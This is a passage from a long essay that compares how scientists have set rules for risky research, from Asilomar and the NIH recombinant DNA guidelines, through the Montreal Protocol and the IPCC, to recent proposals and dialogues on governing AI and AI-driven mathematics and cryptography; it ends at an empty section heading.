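The scientists did not agree at first. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to lift the pause and leave safety to each laboratory's judgement. On the third evening the lawyers pointed out that a technician who fell ill could sue, which made written rules more attractive. The organisers drafted a text overnight, and nearly everyone voted for it the next morning.

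The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) recommended that most of the work resume, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. Laboratories would use both physical and biological containment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms with filtered air. Biological containment, which the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner championed, meant working with bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as copying genes from highly dangerous microbes, would have to wait.

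The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment. Nobody had measured the risks, so the NIH's advisers estimated them by how closely a species was related to humans, reasoning that DNA from a close relative was more likely to carry something that could infect people. A scientist could put frog DNA into a weakened strain of *E. coli* in a P2 laboratory. Mouse DNA needed P3. Monkey DNA needed either P4 or a still weaker strain, so stronger containment of one kind could make up for weaker containment of the other.

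The middle level of biological containment required that no more than one bacterium in 100 million be able to perpetuate the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so spilling that much might leave ten that could. Laboratories using the weakened strain therefore still needed physical barriers.

### From norm to grant condition

Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA research, although members introduced more than a dozen bills. Instead, the NIH made its guidelines a condition of its grants. The guidelines required universities to set up safety committees and register experiments. From 1978, a university that took NIH money for recombinant DNA work had to apply the rules to all such work on its premises, whoever paid for it. A violation could put funding for the university's other projects at risk, so a careless scientist's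 colleagues had their own reason to object.

The NIH used this power against Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, who in 1980 put recombinant DNA into patients in Israel and Italy without the required approval. He lost federal grants and resigned as head of a division.

The NIH also relaxed the rules as evidence came in. In 1977 specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not accidentally turn into an epidemic germ. In NIH-commissioned experiments, mice did not become infected when researchers fed or injected them with live bacteria carrying a tumour virus's DNA in a plasmid, a small ring of DNA. The NIH loosened the guidelines in 1978 and several times afterwards, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only the lowest levels of containment. It could do this without any scientist having to break with colleagues,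 because the original rules had tied each restriction to a testable estimate.

### What the biologists left out

The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* calls the meeting a watershed in regulation whose wider implications remain controversial. The organisers had kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, and had chosen nearly all the participants from people who wanted to do the research. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists were making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of ordinary residents studied them. The board let the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards, which suggests that including the public earlier would not have wrecked the agreement.

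Berg's defence was that the meeting had only a few days and that laboratory safety was the urgent question. Biologists were also competent to answer it. If they had tried to settle the ethics of gene therapy as well, they would probably have agreed on nothing. Leaving out weapons looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union, whose scientists attended, was secretly starting a programme to use the new genetics in germ warfare. But the Soviet Union had already signed a treaty banning such weapons, and a resolution from a conference of biologists would hardly have stopped the programme.

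### Two later attempts

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, brought more than 100 AI researchers and others to the same conference centre. They produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, keeping only those that at least 90 percent of the participants supported. The principles include cooperation among developers so that nobody cuts corners on safety, and strict controls on AI systems that improve themselves. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI signed them, and California's legislature endorsed them in 2018.

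The 90 percent rule favoured general statements that few would dispute. The biologists had specified what kind of laboratory was needed for work with mouse DNA, but the AI principles were too vague for anyone to tell whether a developer was following them, and no funder made them a condition of funding. In March 2023 the same institute called for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Tens of thousands of people signed the call, but no leading developer announced a pause. Chinese and Western scientists have since proposed more specific red lines for AI.

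Biologists had more success when they tried setting rules for their own field again. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* against making mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules are left- or right-handed, like gloves, and all known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems, and the viruses that prey on bacteria, recognise their targets largely by shape, so they might miss it, and it could spread through people, animals and crops. The scientists thought such an organism was at least ten years away. They asked laboratories not to build one and funders to say they would not fund it, but wanted work on mirror-image drugs to continue because these molecules cannot reproduce on their own.

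One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had worked towards a mirror cell and stopped. In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss what to restrict, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a moratorium on making mirror organisms. The remaining argument is about how early in the research to stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would help chemists make long-lasting drugs, but it would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. So far restraint has required little sacrifice, as in 1974, because nobody had a product to lose and few people were trying to build a whole cell.

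### The mathematicians' declarations

Mathematicians tried to set terms for AI companies in 2026, when the companies' models began solving problems that had been open for decades. They complained mostly about damage to their own discipline and only partly about danger to the public, but their efforts still show what a profession can get from developers that do not depend on it for money.

About 60 people from ten countries discussed automated mathematics at a conference in Leiden in September 2025, and a smaller group then spent eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). It was published on 2 June with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union, and 4,445 people had signed it by late November. Its standards include disclosing the use of AI, crediting earlier work, keeping humans responsible for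 correctness and publishing results in peer-reviewed venues, with press releases only as a supplement. The declaration calls on companies that work with mathematicians to follow the same standards and to let their staff speak openly about company policy. Unlike the Asilomar organisers, the drafters addressed weapons and surveillance, and they urged mathematicians to withdraw from harmful work and governments to regulate the industry. They acknowledged that mathematicians have a recognised voice in universities and public policy but "no comparable role in the corporate decision-making" that increasingly affects their field.

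The second declaration appeared on 11 September, a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems, as Howlett reported in *25 winners of math's ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. All 25 of its first signatories held the Fields Medal. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, regretted that they had no time to consult more widely. The medallists accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but they argued that a solution matters mainly as a sign of new understanding. In their view, companies that rush out answers as a benchmark, without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work, could destroy the conditions that produce new ideas. They said that the companies must address this urgently, but did not list specific demands.

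Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that ideas of what counts as understanding have always changed. He pointed out that mathematicians already accept some human proofs that no individual can fully absorb, and that a community could learn to interpret AI's proofs in the same way. This is a fair answer to the fear of unreadable proofs, but it does not address the complaint about credit.

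OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. The mathematicians preferred to be independent and, with the company's agreement, set up their own group of nine unpaid members, described in AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The members included Timothy Gowers, who had declined to sign the medallists' letter, and Martin Hairer, who had signed it. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, admitted that companies could simply ignore the group, but thought it would be hypocritical to demand change and then refuse to talk. On the day the group became public, OpenAI reported in its own *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it had begun training on 28 August had already resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems.

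AGMAI collected over 600 replies from mathematicians and published its advice on 29 September 2026 in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*. A week later, OpenAI released its results and explained its choices in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

| What the advisory group asked for | What OpenAI did on 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | Said it was important to go on testing internal models |
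| Publish the prompts, summarised reasoning, time and cost for each result | Published ten summaries of reasoning and estimates of computing used |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published statistics on attempted problems |
| Put results in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used the code-sharing site GitHub while looking at community-hosted alternatives |
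| Pay for work to understand the results, through independent bodies | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

The mathematicians got some of what they wanted on how OpenAI published, but nothing on whether it should do the work this way at all. The Association for Human Mathematics, or AHM (2026), called the release of more than 700 files "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Two weeks later, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard and instead recommended lasting partnerships with companies, guided by mathematicians (Harvard CMSA, *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI*, 2026). A boycott is the closest thing the profession has to the NIH's power over grants, but it would need far more agreement among mathematicians than these responses show.

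### When companies do the research

In 1975 most molecular biologists relied on public grants, and the Asilomar organisers wrote that their techniques had no practical application yet. Within three years, private money was making a difference. Boyer, who had signed the 1974 letter, co-founded Genentech in 1976, and by 1978 it was racing a Harvard team to make human insulin in bacteria. The Harvard team wanted to use natural human DNA and had to fly to a British military laboratory to find a P4 room. Genentech's scientists avoided the strictest rules by building the gene from chemicals, and they won the race. The NIH could not punish private companies by cutting off grants if they had none, but most companies followed the guidelines voluntarily, partly because they feared lawsuits and stricter laws.

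Frontier AI developers are far more like Genentech than like Stanford in 1974. They raise private money and compete for customers, and one of them could lose its lead by pausing for seven months. A norm among AI researchers can still matter if enough of them would rather resign than break it, but no funder enforces it. Enforcement would have to come from elsewhere, such as a law or the terms of government contracts.

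The dispute over cryptography in December 2026 shows how restraint works when companies hold the dangerous findings. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described two new attacks that its researchers found with an AI model, neither of which affected systems in use. Later, while testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found more serious mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported them to the US government.

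The Trump administration then asked the companies to pause this work, according to VandeHei (2026) in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, but it is unclear whether all of them did. Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results. VandeHei wrote that the companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, disputed reports that it had asked for a pause.

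In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Both plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics, by mid-2027. They did not announce a pause and defended further testing, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act.

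They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had made the case a day earlier. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supported caution in disclosing discoveries but not slowing discovery itself. People trust a cipher because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. Nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories, so a pause by honest researchers would leave the weaknesses for others to find. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the two AI companies have an obvious interest in carrying on, but the argument is a good one for cryptography, because the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone looks for them. A mirror bacterium or a more dangerous AI model will exist only if somebody makes it, so her reasoning gives much less support to those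 who oppose a pause in building such things.

In October mathematicians were pressing OpenAI to publish more about how it got its results. By December it had good reasons to publish less, but secrecy also has drawbacks. The biologists at Asilomar argued about the risks of their work in front of journalists and colleagues from other countries. The AI companies decided what to disclose in consultation with one government, although people everywhere rely on the cryptography in question. Without the methods, independent cryptographers cannot check how serious the weaknesses are, and any government that Washington has not briefed has to trust two companies and an intelligence agency.

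## The ozone panels and the IPCC: scientific assessment beside a treaty

Governments have handled ozone depletion and climate change far more openly than the AI companies' cryptographic findings. They had scientists from many countries assess and publish the evidence while they negotiated treaties. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) sponsored both efforts. Countries have since phased out nearly 99 percent of ozone-destroying chemicals, but carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60 percent higher than in 1990.

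### Ozone: from a hypothesis to a treaty

Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would damage it. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because they react with almost nothing. For the same reason, nothing near the ground breaks them down. They drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, and two reactions follow:

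Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.

Nobody had observed any ozone loss, and the calculated loss kept changing as chemists measured the reactions more accurately. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss from continued emissions at about 7 percent in 1976, 16.5 percent in 1979, 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. The European Community, whose chemical companies exported CFCs, did much less, and some Europeans suspected that American companies wanted controls because they had substitutes ready. Each side could cite a national assessment that supported its position.

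In 1985 WMO, UNEP, NASA and several other agencies produced a single assessment, in which about 150 scientists from 11 countries reviewed the whole field. They reported that the amounts of the two main CFCs in the air had nearly doubled in ten years. The danger depended chiefly on whether emissions grew, because steady emissions would thin the ozone layer slowly, but emissions that rose by a few percent a year could eventually cause severe losses. In his history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson gives this assessment much of the credit for the treaty, because it left opponents of controls with no respectable rival assessment to cite.

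The ozone hole was discovered separately. In May 1985, three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40 percent since the mid-1970s. No model had predicted this. Because nobody knew the cause, the treaty negotiators agreed to leave the hole out of their calculations, although it made the public more anxious. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which would halve CFC production and consumption in developed countries by the end of the century. Two weeks later, scientists who had flown instruments into the hole from southern Chile announced that ozone fell steeply exactly where chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) rose.

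In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists, published a new analysis of satellite and ground measurements. It found that ozone over the populated northern latitudes had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent between 1969 and 1986, with larger losses in winter, and attributed the ozone hole to chlorine from man-made chemicals. Earlier that month DuPont, the world's largest maker of CFCs, had refused a request from three US senators to stop making them. Nine days after the panel reported, DuPont announced that it would stop. Few cases offer better evidence that a scientific assessment can change a decision, because the same company answered the same question before and after it. However, DuPont already faced a compulsory cut of half and expected to sell the substitutes, which may also have influenced its decision.

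### Clauses that tied the treaty to the science

Many of the negotiators knew that the 1987 limits were too weak, and they wrote two ways of correcting them into the protocol. Article 6 requires the parties to reassess the controls at least every four years from 1990, based on reports from expert panels convened beforehand. Article 2 allows them to tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers through an "adjustment", which binds every party about six months after official notice. Normally, a change to a treaty binds only the countries that ratify it, and ratification can take years. The parties can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds vote if they fail to reach consensus, though they have always reached it.

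| Meeting | Limit on CFCs in developed countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | half of the 1986 level by the end of the century |
| London, 1990 | zero by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | zero by 1996 |

Developing countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs, longer than other countries, and from 1990 a fund paid their extra costs. Adding a new chemical to the treaty still requires an amendment that countries must ratify, as happened with the hydrofluorocarbons that replaced many CFCs. The panels also send their reports to the parties without governments editing the wording.

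### Engineers as assessors

Atmospheric scientists could judge how much chlorine was too much, but not whether a hospital or a telephone company could do without CFCs. The parties gave that question to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel and its committees, one for each main use of the chemicals, and filled many of their seats with engineers from industry.

In 1987 electronics companies believed they could not clean circuit boards without a solvent called CFC-113, and US military specifications in effect required it. Engineers from companies including AT&T and Northern Telecom tested alternatives alongside regulators and military staff. Cleaners based on water or citrus extracts worked, and with better soldering many boards did not need cleaning. Northern Telecom had stopped using CFC-113 by 1992 and said the change saved money. The committee on halons, the gases used to put out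 fires, found that people were releasing a good deal of the gas in tests and training, and that recycled stocks could cover the essential uses. Governments ended halon production in developed countries in 1994, two years before they ended CFC production there.

This arrangement worked because many of the engineers came from companies that used CFCs rather than made them. They wanted to know what their competitors had discovered, and an engineer who called a substitute impossible might be sitting beside someone who had already installed it. The panel judged what was feasible, and governments decided what to require. The arrangement worked less well for methyl bromide, a pesticide that many growers did not want to give up. American strawberry farmers were still getting exemptions a decade after the 2005 deadline.

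### What the protocol prevented

Researchers estimate the harm avoided by modeling a world without controls. Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues (2009) assumed that production of ozone-destroying chemicals kept growing by 3 percent a year. In their simulation, the world lost 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. The US Environmental Protection Agency has estimated that the treaty will prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so the treaty has also slowed global warming.

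These figures probably overstate the treaty's effect, because somebody would surely have acted after the ozone had visibly thinned. A study by Harry Slaper and colleagues (1996) is more informative, since it compares versions of the treaty. In its projections, skin cancer rates in the United States and north-west Europe roughly quadruple by 2100 with no controls and double under the original 1987 limits. With the Copenhagen changes, the increase peaks at about 10 percent. Most of the protection therefore came from the later tightening, which the assessments and adjustments made possible.

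### Cheap substitutes, few producers

Sceptics reply that ozone was an easy case. A few rich countries produced most of the world's CFCs. DuPont made about a quarter of them but earned only about 2 percent of its revenue from them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), cites an official American estimate from the 1980s that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion. Had the United States made the same cuts alone, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion, so acting alone would have paid even if that estimate was 60 times too high. The United States was thus a "privileged group" in Olson's sense. For the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gases, one model Sunstein cites put American costs at $325 billion and benefits at $12 billion. Later research has put climate damage much higher,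 but figures like these help explain why American governments treated the two agreements so differently.

The objection is largely right about why ozone was easier than climate, but less convincing as a reason to think the science did not matter. Nearly all the benefit in the ozone calculation was avoided skin cancer decades ahead, which nobody could have estimated without atmospheric models. The cheap substitutes also came mostly after the controls. DuPont had shelved its research on them around 1980, when regulation looked unlikely, and said in 1986 that it could have some ready in about five years if there were a market. The science gave governments a reason to create that market, and the technology panel then showed them how quickly they could phase out the old chemicals. If the substitutes had turned out to be expensive, the phase-out would probably have been much slower, even with the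 same panels.

### How the IPCC makes a report

WMO and UNEP founded the IPCC in 1988, the year after the Montreal Protocol. The US government had favoured an intergovernmental body, partly because it did not want independent scientists to control the advice. The panel has 195 member countries, and hundreds of volunteer scientists write its assessments, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). Three working groups cover the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways to limit it. A synthesis report combines their findings.

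The IPCC's physical science report of August 2021 took more than four years to produce. Experts met in Addis Ababa in May 2017 to draft an outline, and governments approved it chapter by chapter that September. Governments and observer organisations then nominated authors. The IPCC's Bureau, a group of scientists whom the governments elect, chose among them for expertise and for a balance of regions, sexes and experience. The final team had 234 authors.

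The authors wrote a first draft for other experts to criticise, a second for experts and governments, and a final one for governments. Reviewers sent about 78,000 comments in all. The authors had to answer each comment in writing, and separate review editors checked that they did so fairly. The finished report cited more than 14,000 publications.

Officials then met online for two weeks to approve the Summary for Policymakers. The chair puts one sentence at a time on a screen, and delegates propose changes until nobody objects. The scientists are present and can refuse any wording that the chapters do not support. In Madrid in 1995, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted a statement about human influence on the climate, and delegates went through a long list of adjectives before they settled on "discernible". Governments can also delete material from the summary. In Berlin in 2014 they removed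 graphs of emissions sorted by countries' income, which some feared would be used against them in treaty talks. The graphs stayed in the full report, which governments accept without rewriting.

Line-by-line approval makes the summary somewhat less clear, but a government that has accepted every sentence finds it hard to dispute the science at the next negotiation. The ozone panels never needed such approval, perhaps because their parties had already agreed to act and wanted to know how fast.

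### What "likely" means

The IPCC attaches numbers to ordinary words so that authors in different chapters, and readers in different languages, mean the same thing by them.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | at least 99% |
| Extremely likely | at least 95% |
| Very likely | at least 90% |
| Likely | at least 66% |
| About as likely as not | 33% to 66% |
| Unlikely | at most 33% |
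| Very unlikely | at most 10% |

A separate scale, from very low to very high confidence, describes how good the evidence is and how much experts agree about it. Authors can use it when they have no basis for a probability.

The IPCC's 2021 report gave a best estimate of 3°C for how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. "Likely" leaves up to one chance in three that the true figure lies outside the range. If that chance is split evenly between the two ends, there may be one chance in six of more than 4°C, and by the same reasoning one in twenty of more than 5°C. In experiments by the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues, people took the IPCC's probability terms to be less extreme than the IPCC intended, and printing the numbers beside the words helped.

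The scale also lets readers follow a judgement over time. In 2001 the IPCC called it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming. The panel judged it very likely in 2007 and extremely likely in 2013 that humans were the main cause, and in 2021 it called human influence on the warming "unequivocal".

Governments have sometimes acted on such findings. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the IPCC's timetable notes that the fifth assessment has been credited with informing the temperature goal of the 2015 Paris Agreement. In the clearest case, the Paris conference asked the IPCC how warming could be limited to 1.5°C, and the panel reported in 2018 that carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050. Britain's climate advisers relied on that report when they recommended a net-zero target for 2050, which Parliament made law in 2019. But global emissions have kept rising,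 and the IPCC has no equivalent of the ozone treaty's adjustments, which can tighten countries' limits in response to new findings.

### The fight over the seventh report

The IPCC's reports have taken longer and longer. Carbon Brief's dates for each cycle give the following intervals.

| Assessment | Start | Time to agree a timetable | Start to synthesis report |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Nov 1988 | 7 months | 1 year 9 months |
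| Second | Feb 1992 | 1 year 4 months | 3 years 10 months |
| Third | Sep 1997 | 1 year 1 month | 4 years |
| Fourth | Apr 2002 | 1 year 8 months | 5 years 7 months |
| Fifth | Apr 2008 | 1 year 5 months | 6 years 7 months |
| Sixth | Oct 2015 | 1 year 11 months | 7 years 5 months |
| Seventh | Jul 2023 | not agreed after 3 years 5 months | due in 2029 |

The pandemic and an unusual number of special reports lengthened the sixth cycle. The seventh is stuck because governments disagree about when its reports should come out. Under the Paris Agreement, countries review their collective progress every five years in a "global stocktake", and the next one ends in November 2028. Many countries, including small island states and most of Europe, want all three working-group reports out before then. India, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kenya are among those that want the reports on impacts and on limiting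 climate change to come later.

The second group says that poorer countries need more time to publish research and review drafts. Patricia Nying'uro, who represents Kenya at the IPCC, has said that the faster schedule does not let developing countries contribute meaningfully. The IPCC's working-group leaders reply that the review periods overlap on purpose, so that experts can see two drafts together. Kari de Pryck of the University of Geneva told Carbon Brief that "clearly, there is obstruction", but she also thought that some of the points about inclusion were legitimate. Obstruction and legitimate concerns can both be present, since several oil producers want the delay and so do countries with few climate scientists. Under the consensus rule, the panel cannot satisfy one group without satisfying the other.

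In October 2026 the IPCC met in Addis Ababa and failed, for the sixth session running, to agree a timetable for its reports. Delegates narrowed the choice to four options, according to *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, an advocacy group. Two options would publish all three reports between April and October 2028, and two would delay one or two of the reports until 2029. Even the quickest option would deliver only the physical science report before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028. The other two reports could still influence the final, political phase, when governments would feel pressure to promise more.

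At its resumed session, held online in December, the IPCC agreed a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until a March meeting in Singapore, as Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reported. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, had earlier said that a decision was needed by the end of 2026 to publish in time for the stocktake. Robert Vautard, who helps lead the physical science group, called the panel's upbeat press release "misleading", because work would continue only under very difficult conditions.

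By then the panel had lost its most powerful member. The United States missed an IPCC session for the first time in early 2025, in Hangzhou, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*. On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered a withdrawal from 66 international bodies and agreements, including the IPCC and the climate convention it serves. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), said that supporting them was contrary to American interests. American universities have formed an alliance to nominate authors in the government's place, so the country's scientists can still take part. American funding is harder to replace. The panel was already spending more than it received, although Sweden has promised to raise its contribution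 by 150 percent, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC* (2026), an account of the March session in Bangkok.

The ozone treaty requires an assessment at least every four years, so no country gains anything by arguing about the date. But the IPCC's governments have to renegotiate the schedule in every cycle.

### When agreement hides the worst case

A body that reports only what its members agree on may leave out dangers they disagree about. Michael Oppenheimer of Princeton University and three colleagues argued this in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), using that year's IPCC projections of sea-level rise as their example.

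The IPCC's 2001 report gave a range of 9 to 88 centimetres for sea-level rise by 2100. The 2007 report gave 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but this range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. Satellites had recently shown some glaciers speeding up, and the models could not reproduce it, so the authors had no number they could all defend. They explained this in the text, adding that the upper end would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher if ice flow increased in step with temperature, and that larger values could not be excluded. Many readers still took 59 centimetres to be the maximum.

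Suppose nine experts out of ten expect sea level to rise by at most 60 centimetres, and the tenth, for serious reasons, expects two metres. A consensus report might give only the 60-centimetre figure. But a city planning a sea wall also needs the tenth expert's estimate, even though the majority is probably correct. If the extra height costs 1 unit, a flood costs 50, and there is a 10 percent chance that the tenth expert is right, then the expected loss from a low wall is 5 units and the city should build higher.

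Oppenheimer and his colleagues wanted the IPCC to give such views more room and to use evidence other than models, such as past climates and structured surveys of experts. The panel moved considerably in that direction. Its 2010 instructions told authors to describe unlikely outcomes with serious consequences, and Oppenheimer helped lead the sea-level chapter of a 2019 special report. In 2021 the panel gave a likely range for sea-level rise of roughly 0.3 to 1 metre by 2100 across its scenarios. It added in the summary, with low confidence, that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out under very high emissions. Governments approved the summary line by line, including that sentence, so consensus procedures can produce a warning about extremes if authors are told to look for them.

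The IPCC does not always understate risks. Its 2007 report on impacts said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a claim that came from outside the peer-reviewed literature and was badly wrong. The error led to an independent review of the panel's procedures in 2010. Past projections of global temperature have been fairly accurate. The charge of understatement best fits projections of ice and sea level, where the processes were poorly understood and the models left out part of them.

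### An IPCC for AI

People have proposed copying the IPCC for AI since at least 2018, when Canada and France announced plans for an international panel on AI. Those plans led in 2020 to the Global Partnership on AI, a looser forum for projects and advice. In the *Financial Times* in October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. Ho and colleagues described a similar body, the Commission on Frontier AI, the same year.

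In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) of Stanford University argues that researchers should form a scientific consensus through NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. In his view, thousands of papers provide evidence and the *International AI Safety Report* summarises it well, but nobody forms a consensus about it. He considers the summits at which world leaders discuss AI too political for this. He suggests cheap trials at NeurIPS, such as a standing working group, a special track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers' opinions before and after the conference.

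He picks two questions to start with. The first is which tests are valid, because regulators want developers to use state-of-the-art tests but experts have not settled which ones those are. The second is what threshold should decide which models a law covers. The usual choice, the amount of computing used in training, is easy to measure but may be a poor guide to danger. Both questions are sensible choices because specialists can make progress on them without deciding how much risk society should accept, as with the questions that the ozone treaty gave to its engineers.

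The choice of NeurIPS is harder to defend. The conference depends heavily on money from AI companies, though Bommasani thinks it could manage this conflict of interest with rules like those it already uses for reviewing papers. That might satisfy researchers, but governments would have had no part in the result. NeurIPS might reach a credible answer on testing and still need another body to give it authority with them. Bommasani also concedes that seeking consensus can leave out extreme possibilities, and that AI experts disagree most about those.

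*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and risk raised more practical doubts. Participants liked the idea of an IPCC-style body that would compare several independent models of AI risk. Policymakers can be more confident in a result when models built on different assumptions agree on it. Even models that disagree about the size of a danger may rank the remedies in the same order. But participants expected governments to put pressure on the body, as they have on the IPCC, and AI developers to do the same, since both have reasons to prefer low estimates. Broad participation would make the body more legitimate, but it would also give governments and developers more ways to influence it.

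The models are poorly suited to such an exercise. Climate scientists can check projections against measured temperatures, and insurers can check flood models against actual floods, but nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against an event that has not happened. The models also cover only a few of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so participants thought many of them gave minimum estimates. A summary that treated a minimum as the central estimate would repeat the sea-level mistake of 2007. For now, an AI panel could describe its findings more honestly with the IPCC's confidence scale than with its probabilities.

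Timing is also a problem. Jackson and colleagues report general agreement that risk models should be updated when the evidence changes, for instance when a much more capable AI model appears, and not only on fixed dates. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the IPCC's recent assessment cycles have lasted six to seven years, while the United Nations panel on AI has to report every year.

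Some participants wanted AI developers to produce the basic risk models and outsiders to be free to challenge those models with their own information. The ozone treaty also relied on industry's knowledge, but it could draw on thousands of companies that bought CFCs and were willing to buy substitutes. The companies that make frontier AI models hold most of the information outsiders need about them.

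## Dialogues between Chinese and Western AI scientists

While others debated an IPCC for AI, a few senior scientists from China and the West began meeting on their own, as the Pugwash scientists had in 1957. Their network, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), has met five times since October 2023 and issued a joint statement each time. The founders were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the technology company Baidu.

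Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk founded the Safe AI Forum, which organises the meetings. The forum started inside FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, and became independent in late 2024, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. The organisers state in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* that the forum takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. However, local partners help to host the meetings, and in 2025 one of them was the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that trains its own large models. The meetings are therefore less separate from developers than the funding rule suggests.

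The organisers invite a few dozen people, who discuss the risks and possible rules and write a statement that they sign by name. They presented these statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives in Beijing and Shanghai, and to a group of policymakers in Venice. Unlike at the IPCC, governments do not approve the wording. Anyone who dislikes a statement can decline to sign it, so every statement looks unanimous.

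Most signatories are computer scientists, but some are specialists in law or diplomacy, such as Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* also include the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. Sam Bowman of Anthropic is the only employee of a leading American developer on the first four lists, which include nobody from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

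### From Oxford to Beijing

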